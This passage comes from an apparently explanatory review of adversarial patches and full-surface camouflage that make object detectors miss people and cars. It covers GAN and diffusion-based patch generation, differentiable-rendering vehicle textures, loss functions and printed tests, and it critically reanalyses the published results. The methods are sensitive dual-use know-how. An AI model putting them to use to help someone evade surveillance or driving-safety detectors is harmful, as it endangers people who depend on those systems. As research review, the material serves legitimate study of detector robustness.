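| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 53.5% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD-L | 72.4% | 37.2% | 61.9% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
| L-DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

The black-box search clearly beat the other black-box attacks, two of which serve as controls. A similar evolutionary search that changed pixels directly left Tiny-YOLOv3 with an AP of about 78%. Trying random vectors in the GAN's latent space left it with 68%. So the attack needs both the small latent space and the estimated direction.

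Lapid and colleagues also write that their attack did better than both white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD-L, but in their own figures it beat one and lost to the other on each detector. It did beat both by a wide margin on L-DETR, a transformer-based detector. An attacker with full access should be able to do at least as well as one without, so the white-box attacks were probably poorly tuned for L-DETR. Each black-box figure is also the best of eight settings, whose results on L-DETR ranged from 57.3% to 77.7%.

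Transfer to other detectors was moderate. A patch made for Tiny-YOLOv4 left 31% on Tiny-YOLOv3 and 36% on YOLOv5s, but 80% on L-DETR. All the tests were digital, and the researchers left printed patches to later work.

Forty survey respondents rated nine patches for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, and the group converted the ratings to percentages. The three black-box patches averaged 72%, three patches from the white-box GAN search averaged 60%, and three conspicuous ones averaged about 14%. The white-box GAN patches varied from 25% to 100%, so a different choice of three could easily have reversed the order of the two GAN methods.

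### The two routes side by side

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried both approaches on the same detector, YOLOv3, using street scenes from COCO, a large photo dataset. Their patches had a harder task than the dog patches on T-shirts. A single patch at a fixed position had to suppress the detection of people, cars and bicycles around it, including objects it didn't cover.

For the first route, they trained a small generator, DCGAN, on 1,385 pictures of single flowers while attacking the detector at the same time. The results depended on the number and order of generator updates in each round. A single update before the attack step produced distorted patches that had no effect on nearby objects. A single update after the attack step produced a patch that suppressed more objects but no longer looked like a flower. Two updates, one for realism and one for the attack, produced believable flowers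 that had only a weak effect on the detector. The type of flower also kept changing, from a dandelion to a daisy in one run.

For the second route, Pavlitskaya and colleagues searched the latent spaces of an already trained DCGAN and BigGAN, with the class fixed to "daisy". Here the patches grew darker as the search went on, and after 7,000 rounds on one photograph, the BigGAN patch was completely black. A frozen generator can therefore still produce an unnatural picture if the search goes far enough. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and noise in each round prevented the darkening and gave a daisy in what looked like a field. The black background disappeared even though they describe no limit on the latent vector.

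They then optimised patches on 1,101 photographs and tested them on 45 others. A plain black square lowered the AP averaged over all classes from 43.8% to 4.2%, and the optimised patches lowered it to between 3.4% and 4.4%. These results are too close to distinguish the optimised patches from the black square, so the AP for people alone is more informative.

| Patch | AP for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
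| Black square | 55.2% |
| DCGAN trained during the attack | 46.0% |
| DCGAN, searched | 41.2% |
| BigGAN, searched (three versions) | 32.0% to 41.8% |
| Daisy made with the 2021 method | 40.4% |
| Conspicuous | 28.4% |

The two DCGAN results give the fairest comparison of the routes because both use the same generator design. The search was stronger by about 5 points, a small difference on 45 photographs, but its daisy was too distorted to recognise as a flower. The researchers judged BigGAN's patches the most natural, and one of them came within 4 points of the conspicuous patch. They didn't try to train BigGAN during the attack because of the computation required, so the search's advantage may lie mainly in access to a better generator. An attacker can download a large trained model, but few have the computing resources to retrain one for every new target.

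## What do diffusion models add?

Hu and colleagues expected better image generators to make their patches look more natural. Diffusion models, which power Stable Diffusion and similar text-to-image programs, have since overtaken GANs in image quality, and researchers have used them to make patches since 2023. Diffusion models can also generate images from written descriptions, so an attacker can use one model to create an image of a Pomeranian or a car instead of finding a GAN for each.

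### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model removes noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a photograph $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ at one of, typically, 1,000 levels:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the level $t$ rises, so the mixture contains less of the picture and more noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture.

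To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the program uses that prediction to estimate the clean picture, then mixes the estimate with a little less noise than before. For example, at a level where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and noise of −0.5 becomes 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the estimate of the clean pixel is (0.34 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 0.725, close to the true value of 0.8. At the next level, with $\bar\alpha = 0.81$, the program combines 0.725 with the predicted noise to get about 0.48, and the network predicts the noise again. In the commonly used version called DDIM, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, and 20 to 50 steps are usually enough.

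Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels. For a picture 512 pixels square, the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. BigGAN's latent vector has 120, so an attacker can adjust many more numbers with a diffusion model.

The network receives the prompt as an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the text. At every step it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program multiplies the difference between them, often by 7.5, and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction. If a noise value is 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the real one, the new value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. This keeps the picture close to the description but also magnifies small errors.

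An attacker can therefore change the starting noise, a latent partway through, the embedding of the prompt, or the embedding of the empty prompt. The attacker can also steer the denoising steps themselves. *基于引导扩散模型的自然对抗补丁生成方法*, a Chinese article on guided diffusion, uses the gradient of a predictor of the attack's success to push the denoising towards stronger patches. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, distinguishes six roles that diffusion can play in an attack. The main patch designs fall under the one in which the attacker perturbs the model's latents without changing its weights.

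### Adding noise to a dog and removing it again

In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe is the first diffusion-based natural-looking patch for object detectors. Stable Diffusion generates an initial patch from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". In every round, the program adds fresh noise to the current patch up to the halfway level and removes it in three large steps, using the same prompt. It pastes the result onto people in photographs and calculates the same loss as Hu and colleagues. It then backpropagates the gradient through the denoising steps to update the patch for the next round.

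The detector only processes patches straight from the denoiser, which presumably removes some of the unnatural speckle that direct optimisation would leave. With noise below about 30% of the full range, the patches resembled those from the GAN search. Above about 70%, the pictures looked good, but the attack objective barely influenced them because the noise erased almost all of the previous patch.

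Keeping the prompt weakened the attack very little. A dog patch reduced YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 8.45%. When the researchers dropped the prompt after the first picture, AP was 8.21%, but the patch no longer looked natural. A car patch was slightly more effective than the dog patch, reducing AP to 7.75%.

The next table shows AP on the INRIA photographs, where 100% is the result without a patch. The last column averages over nine detectors, including the one used to optimise the patch.

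| Patch and the detector it was optimised on | That detector | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, YOLOv2 | 11.6% | 41.2% |
| Diffusion, YOLOv3 | 28.5% | 42.0% |
| Diffusion, YOLOv3-tiny | 8.3% | 42.6% |
| Diffusion, YOLOv4 | 14.5% | 55.3% |
| Diffusion, YOLOv4-tiny | 8.5% | 38.4% |
| Diffusion, Faster R-CNN | 37.8% | 43.8% |
| Diffusion, Deformable DETR | 22.0% | 45.2% |
| Diffusion, YOLOv5s | 33.3% | 38.9% |
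| Diffusion, YOLOv7-tiny | 25.3% | 42.1% |
| Diffusion, all nine together | – | 32.4% |
| GAN search, YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7% | 37.0% |
| Conspicuous (Thys and colleagues), YOLOv2 | 2.7% | 19.9% |
| Generated picture, not optimised | – | 66.2% |
| Random noise | – | 72.8% |

On average over the nine detectors, only the diffusion patch that Lin and colleagues optimised on all of them attacks more strongly than the GAN patch, although they write that their patches are stronger. The diffusion patches made for a single detector all do worse than the GAN patch, by 1 to 18 points. When both methods target the same detector, diffusion has a small lead, with 8.5% against 8.7% on YOLOv4-tiny and 11.6% against 12.1% on YOLOv2. The GAN figures match those Hu and colleagues published, so they probably come from that article and not from a new test.

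Optimising on several detectors worked better than it had with the GAN. But the optimisation used all nine test detectors, so the result doesn't show how well the combined patch would work on other detectors.

The group printed the patch on T-shirts at 40 by 30 cm and filmed two people moving about 2 metres from a webcam. AP for the wearer was between 21% and 29% in six scenes. In the two scenes that compared the patches, AP was 21% and 27% with the diffusion patch, and 25% and 33% with the GAN patch. These conditions are as easy as those of the 2021 test, which also used YOLOv4-tiny.

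The larger difference was in appearance. Of 114 survey participants, 69% judged the diffusion patch natural, compared with 14% for a GAN patch and 3% for a conspicuous one. In direct comparisons of patches made for the same detector, 64% to 93% preferred the diffusion patch. The 14% is far below the 62.5% to 75% that GAN patches received in Hu and colleagues' survey. The percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 votes out of 114, which suggests that participants saw one picture per method. The choice of picture may therefore account for much of the difference. The researchers also showed participants examples of what they meant by a natural patch beforehand.

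### Changing the starting noise as waves

In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) change the starting noise, as the GAN search changes its latent vector. They argue that some pictures that a person would call a dog make detectors fail, and that the starting noise is a good place to look for them because noisy versions of different dog pictures are much alike.

As with a GAN's latent vector, pictures deteriorate when the attack moves the starting noise, or latent, too far from a normal distribution. The researchers therefore use the Fourier transform to rewrite the latent as a sum of waves, and change the strengths of the waves, called coefficients. In a latent of only four numbers, changing one coefficient by 2 spreads the change across all four numbers, for example as (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whereas changing one number directly by 2 leaves the other three as they were. The attack changes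 all the coefficients, each within a fixed limit, and then converts the result back into a latent.

The limit alone doesn't keep the noise normal. In the example, raising all four coefficients by 2 gives (2, 0, 0, 0), because the waves add up in the first position and cancel out in the others. The method relies on the changes mostly not lining up like this. Miao and colleagues show pictures in which direct changes to the latent damage the dog more than changes to the waves do.

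They also adjust the embedding of the empty prompt, but only for the first denoising step, and leave the real prompt, "a dog, 8k", fixed. The patches were made on YOLOv2 and tested on six other detectors, where an ordinary generated dog left an average AP of 73.9%. Adjusting only the embedding lowered this to 71.7%, adjusting only the waves to 55.4%, and adjusting both to 44.1%. On YOLOv2, adjusting the embedding as well as the waves improved the result by only 2 points, so the embedding mainly helped with transfer.

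Each cell in the next table gives the AP on the detector used for optimisation, followed by the average AP on the six other detectors.

| Optimised on | Miao and colleagues | GAN search | Conspicuous patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 37.6% / 44.1% | 38.1% / 62.0% | 5.7% / 39.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 43.0% / 46.9% | 55.4% / 58.2% | 13.9% / 58.2% |
| YOLOv4 | 33.1% / 49.5% | 72.5% / 65.0% | 19.7% / 39.3% |
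| YOLOv4-tiny | 22.5% / 44.5% | 57.6% / 50.3% | 14.5% / 59.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 18.7% / 40.8% | 70.1% / 59.3% | 13.4% / 51.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 38.9% / 54.9% | 44.1% / 55.4% | 8.6% / 28.8% |
| SSD | 48.0% / 54.4% | 63.8% / 69.4% | 15.1% / 51.5% |

The diffusion patch beat the GAN patch in every row, but the GAN patches in this test were suspiciously weak. The one made for YOLOv4 left that detector with an AP of 72.5%, only slightly below the 75.9% for a generated dog with no attack in it. On YOLOv4-tiny, the GAN patch left an AP of 57.6%, whereas Hu and colleagues reported 17% at the same nominal patch size. Conspicuous patches were much stronger than the diffusion patch on the detector they were made for. On the other detectors, the diffusion patch was better in three rows and worse in four.

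The wording of the prompt also mattered. With YOLOv2 as the target, "a tree, 8k" lowered the detector's AP further than "a dog, 8k" did, to 31.2%, but it transferred worse, with an AP of 54.0%. The evidence on appearance comes from a model that predicts aesthetic scores, which scored the diffusion patches higher than the GAN ones. There were no human raters or printed patches.

### Starting from a chosen picture

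An attacker can use a prompt to generate a dog, but not a particular dog. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024), first called DiffPatch, instead starts from any picture the attacker supplies and cuts the patch to the outline of the subject.

To do this, they need a latent from which the diffusion model will reproduce the picture. They find it by inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards: the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and the program adds that noise instead of removing it. Each backward step uses a prediction from the cleaner latent because the noisier one doesn't exist yet. This causes small errors, which the exaggeration of the prompt then magnifies, and the reconstructed picture drifts away from the original. Wang and colleagues correct the drift with a technique called null-text inversion. At each step $t$ it adjusts the empty prompt's embedding $\phi_t$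 so that denoising leads back to the latent $z^*_{t-1}$ recorded on the way out:

$$\min_{\phi_t} \; \| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \phi_t, C) \|_2^2$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the current latent and $C$ the embedding of a caption that another model writes automatically. In Miao and colleagues' method the same embedding is a tool of the attack, while here it only preserves the picture and stays fixed afterwards.

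The inversion stops halfway, after 25 of 50 steps. When the researchers inverted all the way to pure noise, small changes grew over the many denoising steps and the picture lost its meaning. The attack then adds a change $\delta$ to the halfway latent, altering each number by at most 0.5, and denoises the result.

A mask marks the outline of the subject. Before inversion, the program replaces everything outside the mask with a plain colour so the background can't interfere. During the attack, it shrinks the mask to the size of the latent and cancels every change outside the outline. Without the mask, details of the picture became visibly distorted.

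The loss averages the scores of all boxes that sufficiently overlap a real person, whereas Lin and colleagues use only the highest score in each photograph. Averaging made the optimisation steadier and faster. The researchers then repeat the whole attack once, with the finished patch as the new reference picture. The limit of 0.5 starts afresh in the second round, so the final patch can be further from the original than a single round would allow.

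The tests covered 11 detectors, which ranged from YOLOv3 to YOLOv12s and included three transformer-based or two-stage models. A patch's success rate against the detector it was made for ranged from 33.5% (YOLOv7-tiny) to 86.1% (YOLOv3-tiny). The table compares patches optimised on YOLOv4-tiny using different methods. T-SEA is a conspicuous patch designed to transfer to other detectors.

| Patch | Success on YOLOv4-tiny | Average of 11 detectors |
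|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 79.1% | 41.8% |
| GAN search | 78.9% | 40.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | 75.0% | 37.8% |
| T-SEA | 56.8% | 45.3% |
| *DAP* | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| *AdvART* | 33.9% | 21.7% |
| The reference picture, unaltered | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| Grey | 30.0% | 18.8% |

The GAN patch is almost as strong as the newest diffusion patch here. The diffusion patch has a larger lead in AP, at 9.2% against 13.7% for the GAN, and its success rate was also 2.5 to 3.9 points higher on three other sets of photographs. A patch made for DETR, a transformer-based detector, outperformed every patch in the table, averaging 50.9%, so the choice of detector to optimise on can matter more than the choice of generator. The unaltered reference picture also beats a grey patch by 8 points on average, so a grey patch is too weak a control for a colourful one.

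Random noise succeeded less often in an irregular shape (15% of cases on average) than in a square of the same area (18%).

The second round of optimisation shows how a stronger attack changes the picture. The researchers measure naturalness with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description.

| Detector | Success, one round | Success, two rounds | CLIP score, one round | CLIP score, two rounds |
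|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

On Faster R-CNN, the patch gained about 1 point in success rate and lost 12 points in resemblance. The success rates in the comparison above are all from the two-round version. With one round, the patch for YOLOv4-tiny has a lower success rate than the GAN patch, although it still does slightly better on AP. Wang and colleagues also measured resemblance with CLIP and didn't ask people to judge it. CLIP only measures how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a cartoon dog", and a distorted dog may still fit it well.

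Their test of printed designs is unusually varied. They took 1,131 photographs of twenty volunteers wearing T-shirts in nine different designs, alone or in groups, the largest with ten or more people. The locations included laboratories, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. The researchers conclude that the shirts help wearers evade YOLOv5s. They show the detector's results over a range of confidence thresholds but don't give an overall success rate. They took the photographs over six months while refining the method, so not all the shirts represent its final version.

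### The cost of a long chain

A GAN makes a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model runs a large network repeatedly. An exact gradient must go back through every run, and storing the runs takes a lot of memory. Even with three denoising steps, Lin and colleagues had to cut the photographs per round from eight to one for YOLOv4. A later appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* describes the adjoint method, which recalculates the intermediate steps on the way back instead of storing them.

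The other two groups take a shortcut. They treat the network's noise predictions as if they didn't depend on the latent. In BadPatch, the contributions of the 25 steps then shrink to a single constant:

$$\nabla_{z_{T/2}} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T/2}}}\, \nabla_{z_0} L$$

The shortcut uses the gradient for the finished latent, multiplied by a fixed number, as the gradient for the halfway latent. The program calculates how the finished picture should change and makes that change in the halfway latent, and the denoiser then makes the result look real. Miao and colleagues keep the exact gradient for the first denoising step and use the shortcut for the rest. Neither group compares the shortcut with the full gradient, so slightly wrong search directions may explain some of the remaining gap between these patches and conspicuous ones.

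### Letting the subject change

In all these methods the attacker chooses the patch's subject in advance, and dogs, cars and trees differ in how well they fool the detector. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) finds the subject by optimisation. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and alternates between adjusting the embedding of the word "dog", which moves the picture towards another subject, such as a bird, and adjusting the starting noise, which changes the details.

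A limit $\tau$ of 0.2 is meant to keep the noise close to a normal distribution. The limit presumably applies to the change in the noise. As printed, the formula would clip the noise itself to between −0.2 and 0.2, but about 84% of values from a standard normal distribution lie outside that range.

Yan and colleagues report an AP of 4.4% on YOLOv2, compared with 9.7% for the best of the earlier natural-looking methods they tested, which included the GAN search and both the 2023 and the Fourier-domain diffusion patches. They also showed 45 people 16 patches and asked each person to pick the four most natural. If people had picked at random, each patch would have been chosen by 25% of them on average. The group's patch for YOLOv3 was chosen by 76%, and six of the group's patches were among the top nine. The vote only ranks the patches against each other, so it doesn't show how many people would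 have called the winner natural if they had seen it alone. An attacker who uses this method loses the ability to choose what the patch depicts, which was one of the main attractions of a text prompt.

Other diffusion patches have less distinctive designs. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also searches the compressed latent space of an existing model, and reports patches that look more natural and attack competitively both digitally and in print.

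## How are whole garments and vehicles camouflaged?

A flat patch works only while it more or less faces the camera. As the surface turns away, the patch's visible width shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 and zero at 90. A patch on a car's bonnet does nothing against a camera behind the car. On a shirt, folds also hide some parts of the pattern and shift others. The printed T-shirt of Xu and colleagues lost much of its effect by 30 degrees.

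Attackers can cover most of a garment or vehicle with an adversarial pattern, so that every view contains a large part of it. Copies of an existing patch would provide this coverage but would look unnatural. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu et al., 2023) points out that a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when repeated all over it. Researchers therefore usually optimise a texture for the whole object, which they call adversarial camouflage. In much of this work, "camouflage" means only that a detector misses the object from many sides, even if people can easily see it.

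### How the gradient reaches the paint

The attacker starts with a 3D model of the car or clothes, built from a mesh of small triangles. Software cuts the mesh open and lays it flat, like the pieces of a sewing pattern. The resulting picture, called a UV map, holds the colour of every point on the surface, and the attack changes these colours.

A renderer turns the mesh and its texture into an image. For each pixel, it traces a line from the camera to the first triangle it hits, blends the nearest texture colours at that point and adjusts the result for the light. Suppose a pixel takes three quarters of its colour from a texture square with brightness 0.2 and one quarter from a square with brightness 0.6. The surface brightness is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30, and in light at 80% of full strength the pixel's brightness is 0.24. Brightening the first square by 0.1 would brighten the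 pixel by 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.06. A differentiable renderer tracks these dependencies, so backpropagation can continue from the detector through the image to the texture.

The program pastes the rendered object onto a background and gives the picture to the detector. The attacker looks for the texture $T$ that solves

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[L\big(F(m \cdot R(M, T, c) + (1-m)\cdot B)\big)\Big]$$

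where $M$ is the mesh, $R$ the renderer, $B$ the background, $F$ the detector and $L$ the loss. The mask $m$ is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere, and $c$ stands for a random camera position and, in newer methods, random lighting. This is expectation over transformation again, with a renderer in place of the step that pastes in a flat patch. A texture square on the far side of the car affects no pixel in a given image and gets no gradient from it, so the program has to render the car from all round before it can optimise the whole surface.

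### Vehicles, from a repeated mosaic to full coverage

Much of the vehicle work uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. CARLA produces realistic street scenes but no gradients. In *CAMOU* (2019), Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues worked around this by training a neural network to imitate both the simulator, which applies a pattern to a car, and the detector, which scores the picture. They alternated between improving this imitation and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score, which doesn't account for how the car looks to people. The pattern was a coarse mosaic of 16 × 16 squares, repeated over the whole car.

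*FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to escape human attention as well as the model's, Dual Attention Suppression (Jiakai Wang, Aishan Liu and colleagues, 2021). The attack draws the model's attention away from the car and keeps the texture close to a chosen starting image so that people are less likely to notice it. It paints only the roof, bonnet and doors, and was aimed mainly at classifiers.

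FCA, short for full-coverage camouflage attack, paints everything except the glass, tyres and lights. The group optimised the texture against YOLOv3 on 12,500 CARLA images from various angles and distances, using a differentiable renderer. Their objective is

$$0.05\,L_{iou} + L_{obj} + 0.5\,L_{cls} + L_{smooth}$$

$L_{obj}$ is the objectness score, and $L_{cls}$ is the score for "car". $L_{iou}$ is the intersection over union (IoU) of the detector's box and the true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box has an IoU of 1, and a box twice as wide and twice as high as the car has an IoU of 0.25. Lowering $L_{iou}$ pushes the detector's box off the car. $L_{smooth}$ is a version of total variation.

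The next table shows how often four detectors still found the car correctly in 3,000 simulated images. FCA was not optimised on any of these detectors. Universal Physical Camouflage is Huang and colleagues' method, which kept its patterns close to natural images.

| Texture | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 92% | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Universal Physical Camouflage | 82% | 77% | 75% | 82% |
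| CAMOU | 74% | 70% | 74% | 76% |
| Dual Attention Suppression | 73% | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| Dual Attention Suppression, full coverage | 61% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| FCA | 32% | 34% | 29% | 31% |

Extending Dual Attention Suppression to the full surface, as the fifth row presumably does, lowered the detection rate by 11 to 19 points. FCA lowered it by a further 17 to 28 points, so coverage explains less than half of FCA's lead over the original method. The rest probably comes from attacking a detector directly and not having to keep its pattern close to a starting image.

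Wang, Jiang and colleagues write that their camouflage seems natural to humans, but only the smoothness term in their objective concerns its appearance. Sharif and colleagues also used a smoothness term for the eyeglass frames they made for printing in 2016, and most people recognised those frames as artificial.

FCA also shows how much a result can depend on the renderer. In a 2024 comparison that used FCA's original renderer, the texture lowered YOLOv3's AP from 89.8% to 26.5%. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the texture on a car inside CARLA itself, where it lowered the same detector's AP only from 52.5% to 49.8%. The starting value was low because this test included fog, darkness and views from directly above. The texture had little effect probably because it had adapted to the simple shading of the renderer used to make it.

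Later methods tried to bring the optimisation closer to the simulator's realistic images. The Differentiable Transformation Attack (DTA), by Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), trains a network to predict how the simulator would change a texture's appearance, including shadows and reflections. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes DTA's goal as a texture that withstands a wide range of such transformations, and mentions no goal for how the texture should look. Like CAMOU, DTA repeats a 16 × 16 mosaic.

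*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the same group's next method, projects a pattern onto the car along three axes, so one pattern fits cars of different shapes. Its main attack term, the "stealth loss", is meant to hide the car only from the detector. It lowers the score for every class, so that the detector doesn't report the car as a boat or a bench either. To make the pattern less noticeable to people, ACTIVE uses a finer texture and a smoothness loss. In the simulator benchmark by Lian and colleagues, ACTIVE reached success rates above 70%, while some other vehicle attacks never passed 20%. Attacks on vehicles reduced average recall by up to 50%, far more than attacks on people did. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks did better because they were optimised in 3D. Even so, most of them had little effect on recent YOLO models.

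RAUCA (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) addresses weather and how exactly the texture fits the car. It adds a network that extracts the lighting and weather from a scene and applies them to the rendered car, and its training used 40,960 images in varied weather. Zhou and colleagues did not set out to address how the car looks to people. An extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), optimises the texture directly on the UV map, so nothing gets lost in converting it for printing. It also replaces 128 fixed viewpoints with a wider range and matches the simulated paint to the material of the real camouflage.

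### Light, gloss and photographs of the real object

In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) simulate lighting and surface material in the renderer. Their method, FPA, picks a random lighting type for each image (a lamp, parallel rays like sunlight, or uniform light from all sides) and varies the light's strength and the surface's reflectivity. One part of the car can then shade another during optimisation. Earlier methods mostly imitated weather by altering the finished image, which can't reproduce such effects.

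Li and colleagues found that FPA lowered YOLOv5's AP on simulated images from 97.9% to 8.8%. When the texture covered only some parts, such as the doors and roof, AP fell only to 41.5%. Coverage mattered less when plain pixel optimisation replaced FPA's image generator, with an AP of 56.5% for partial coverage and 49.3% for full coverage.

In their test of the loss terms, the attack loss alone left AP at 22.6%. Adding a smoothness term made the attack much weaker (53.4%), and adding a penalty for unprintable colours made it a little weaker (28.1%), but adding both made it stronger, giving the 8.8%. Extra restrictions shouldn't strengthen a digital attack, so the optimiser must have stopped well short of the best texture in the other runs. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much each term weakens the attack.

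Lou and colleagues replaced the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many fuzzy, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, colours and opacity until the rendered images match photographs of the object taken from different sides. An attacker can therefore work from photographs of a real car instead of building a model of it in a simulator.

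In the standard version, a blob's colour can change with the viewing angle, which helps to reproduce reflections. As a result, the optimiser in the group's earlier attack gave the car a different pattern for each viewpoint, which paint cannot do. R-PGA stores the surface's own colour, called albedo, separately from its roughness, its metallic shine and the light that falls on it. The attack changes only the albedo, and the program can relight the car during optimisation. A second model adjusts the background to the new light.

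R-PGA also changes how often the optimiser practises each view. Some views are hard to attack whatever the texture, for example because they show mostly windows and wheels. A running table records how well the detector has done for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and the program picks combination $i$, with difficulty $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

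Two views with difficulties of 3 and 1 would get 88% and 12% of the training, whereas ordinary expectation over transformation would give them half each. Lou and colleagues show that this sampling amounts to minimising $\log \sum_i \exp(L_i)$, where $L_i$ is the loss for view $i$. For losses of 3 and 1 this gives 3.13, close to the worst view, while the average is 2. The equivalence is exact only if the table holds the current losses, but it holds a running average. The full method reduced the average AP over six detectors to 6.8%, from 61.3% for the ordinary car. The AP was 9.7% without this sampling and 13.3% with the best competing method.

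These textures transferred less well to two large recent models, lowering DINO's AP from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP's from 93.9% to 67.5%. R-PGA's objective consists only of the detector's confidence, without even a smoothness term, so the method with the strongest simulated results in this group is also the least constrained to look ordinary.

### Tests on a model car

Li et al. and Lou et al. tested their printed camouflage on 1:24 scale models of an Audi Q5, about 20 cm long. Li et al. printed FPA's texture and four rivals on a colour printer, stuck the pieces onto the models, and photographed each 100 times with a phone, at three distances in three places. FPA reduced YOLOv5's AP from 99.5% without camouflage to 44.2%. Its effect was much larger in simulation, where AP fell to 8.8%. In the printed test, AP was 58.6% with RAUCA, 67.5% with ACTIVE, 86.2% with FCA and 87.5% with DTA.

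Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 pictures of each camouflage from all around the model, at distances of 20 to 50 cm. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP).

| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| DTA | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| RAUCA, extended | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
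| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

The R-PGA paper reports a 6.1-point lead over the extended RAUCA, which it calls the best competitor, but ACTIVE did better on average, so the lead is 4.4 points. R-PGA was trained under changing light, yet detection AP against it still doubled between normal and low light. The ranking of the older methods also varies between tests. RAUCA beat ACTIVE by 9 points in Li and colleagues' test, while the extended RAUCA came slightly behind ACTIVE in the R-PGA test. Each group printed its rivals' textures itself, so differences in printing and fitting could explain such gaps.

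Tests on a model car show that the textures still work when printed and photographed, which many digital attacks don't, but they show little about how the textures would perform in traffic. The camera distances of 20 to 50 cm correspond to roughly 5 to 12 metres at full scale, which is close for a road. Lou and colleagues photographed the model from 30 and 60 degrees above, more like the view from a building or a drone than from another car. The tests also don't show how a full-size wrap would perform with seams, dirt and rain on it, or in footage blurred by motion.

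### Blending in with the surroundings

Most of these vehicle methods ask the optimiser for smooth colours at most. FPA has an additional term that resembles camouflage in the ordinary sense. It takes the average colour $c$ of the background, sets a tolerance $w$ on either side, and adds for each pixel $T$ of the texture

$$(T - (c - w))^2 + (T - (c + w))^2 = 2(T-c)^2 + 2w^2$$

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives the right-hand side, where the tolerance only adds a constant. The term therefore pulls every pixel towards the average background colour, just as it would with no tolerance. A car in a desert turns sand-coloured, but nothing gives its surface the desert's shapes or textures.

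Adding this term lowered the success rate against YOLOv5 from 91% to 84% in a desert, from 93% to 87% on grass and from 88% to 85% on a highway. The textures scored as more similar to their surroundings on software measures of colour and structure, which Li and colleagues preferred to human judgements. However, their headline results don't include the term. The version they printed and compared with other methods has the same AP figures as a test run without it.

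Unlike most diffusion patches, FPA changes the diffusion model's weights during training to generate its texture, and Li and colleagues mention no prompt or picture that would make the result look like something recognisable. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), who include members of the group behind RAUCA, do use a prompt in *CNCA*. They write that the most successful vehicle attacks optimise the texture pixel by pixel, which produces conspicuous patterns that people easily identify. CNCA instead uses an existing diffusion model, unchanged, to generate the texture from a description the attacker types in. They report that the attack is about as strong as earlier ones and that people rated the results as more natural.

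*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) edits photographs of vehicles to camouflage them, using separate loss terms to keep the vehicle's shape, match a style and fool the detector. One version takes the style from the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and the other takes it from something that belongs in the scene. A texture matched to one place may stand out when the vehicle moves elsewhere.

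### Clothes that imitate camouflage fabric

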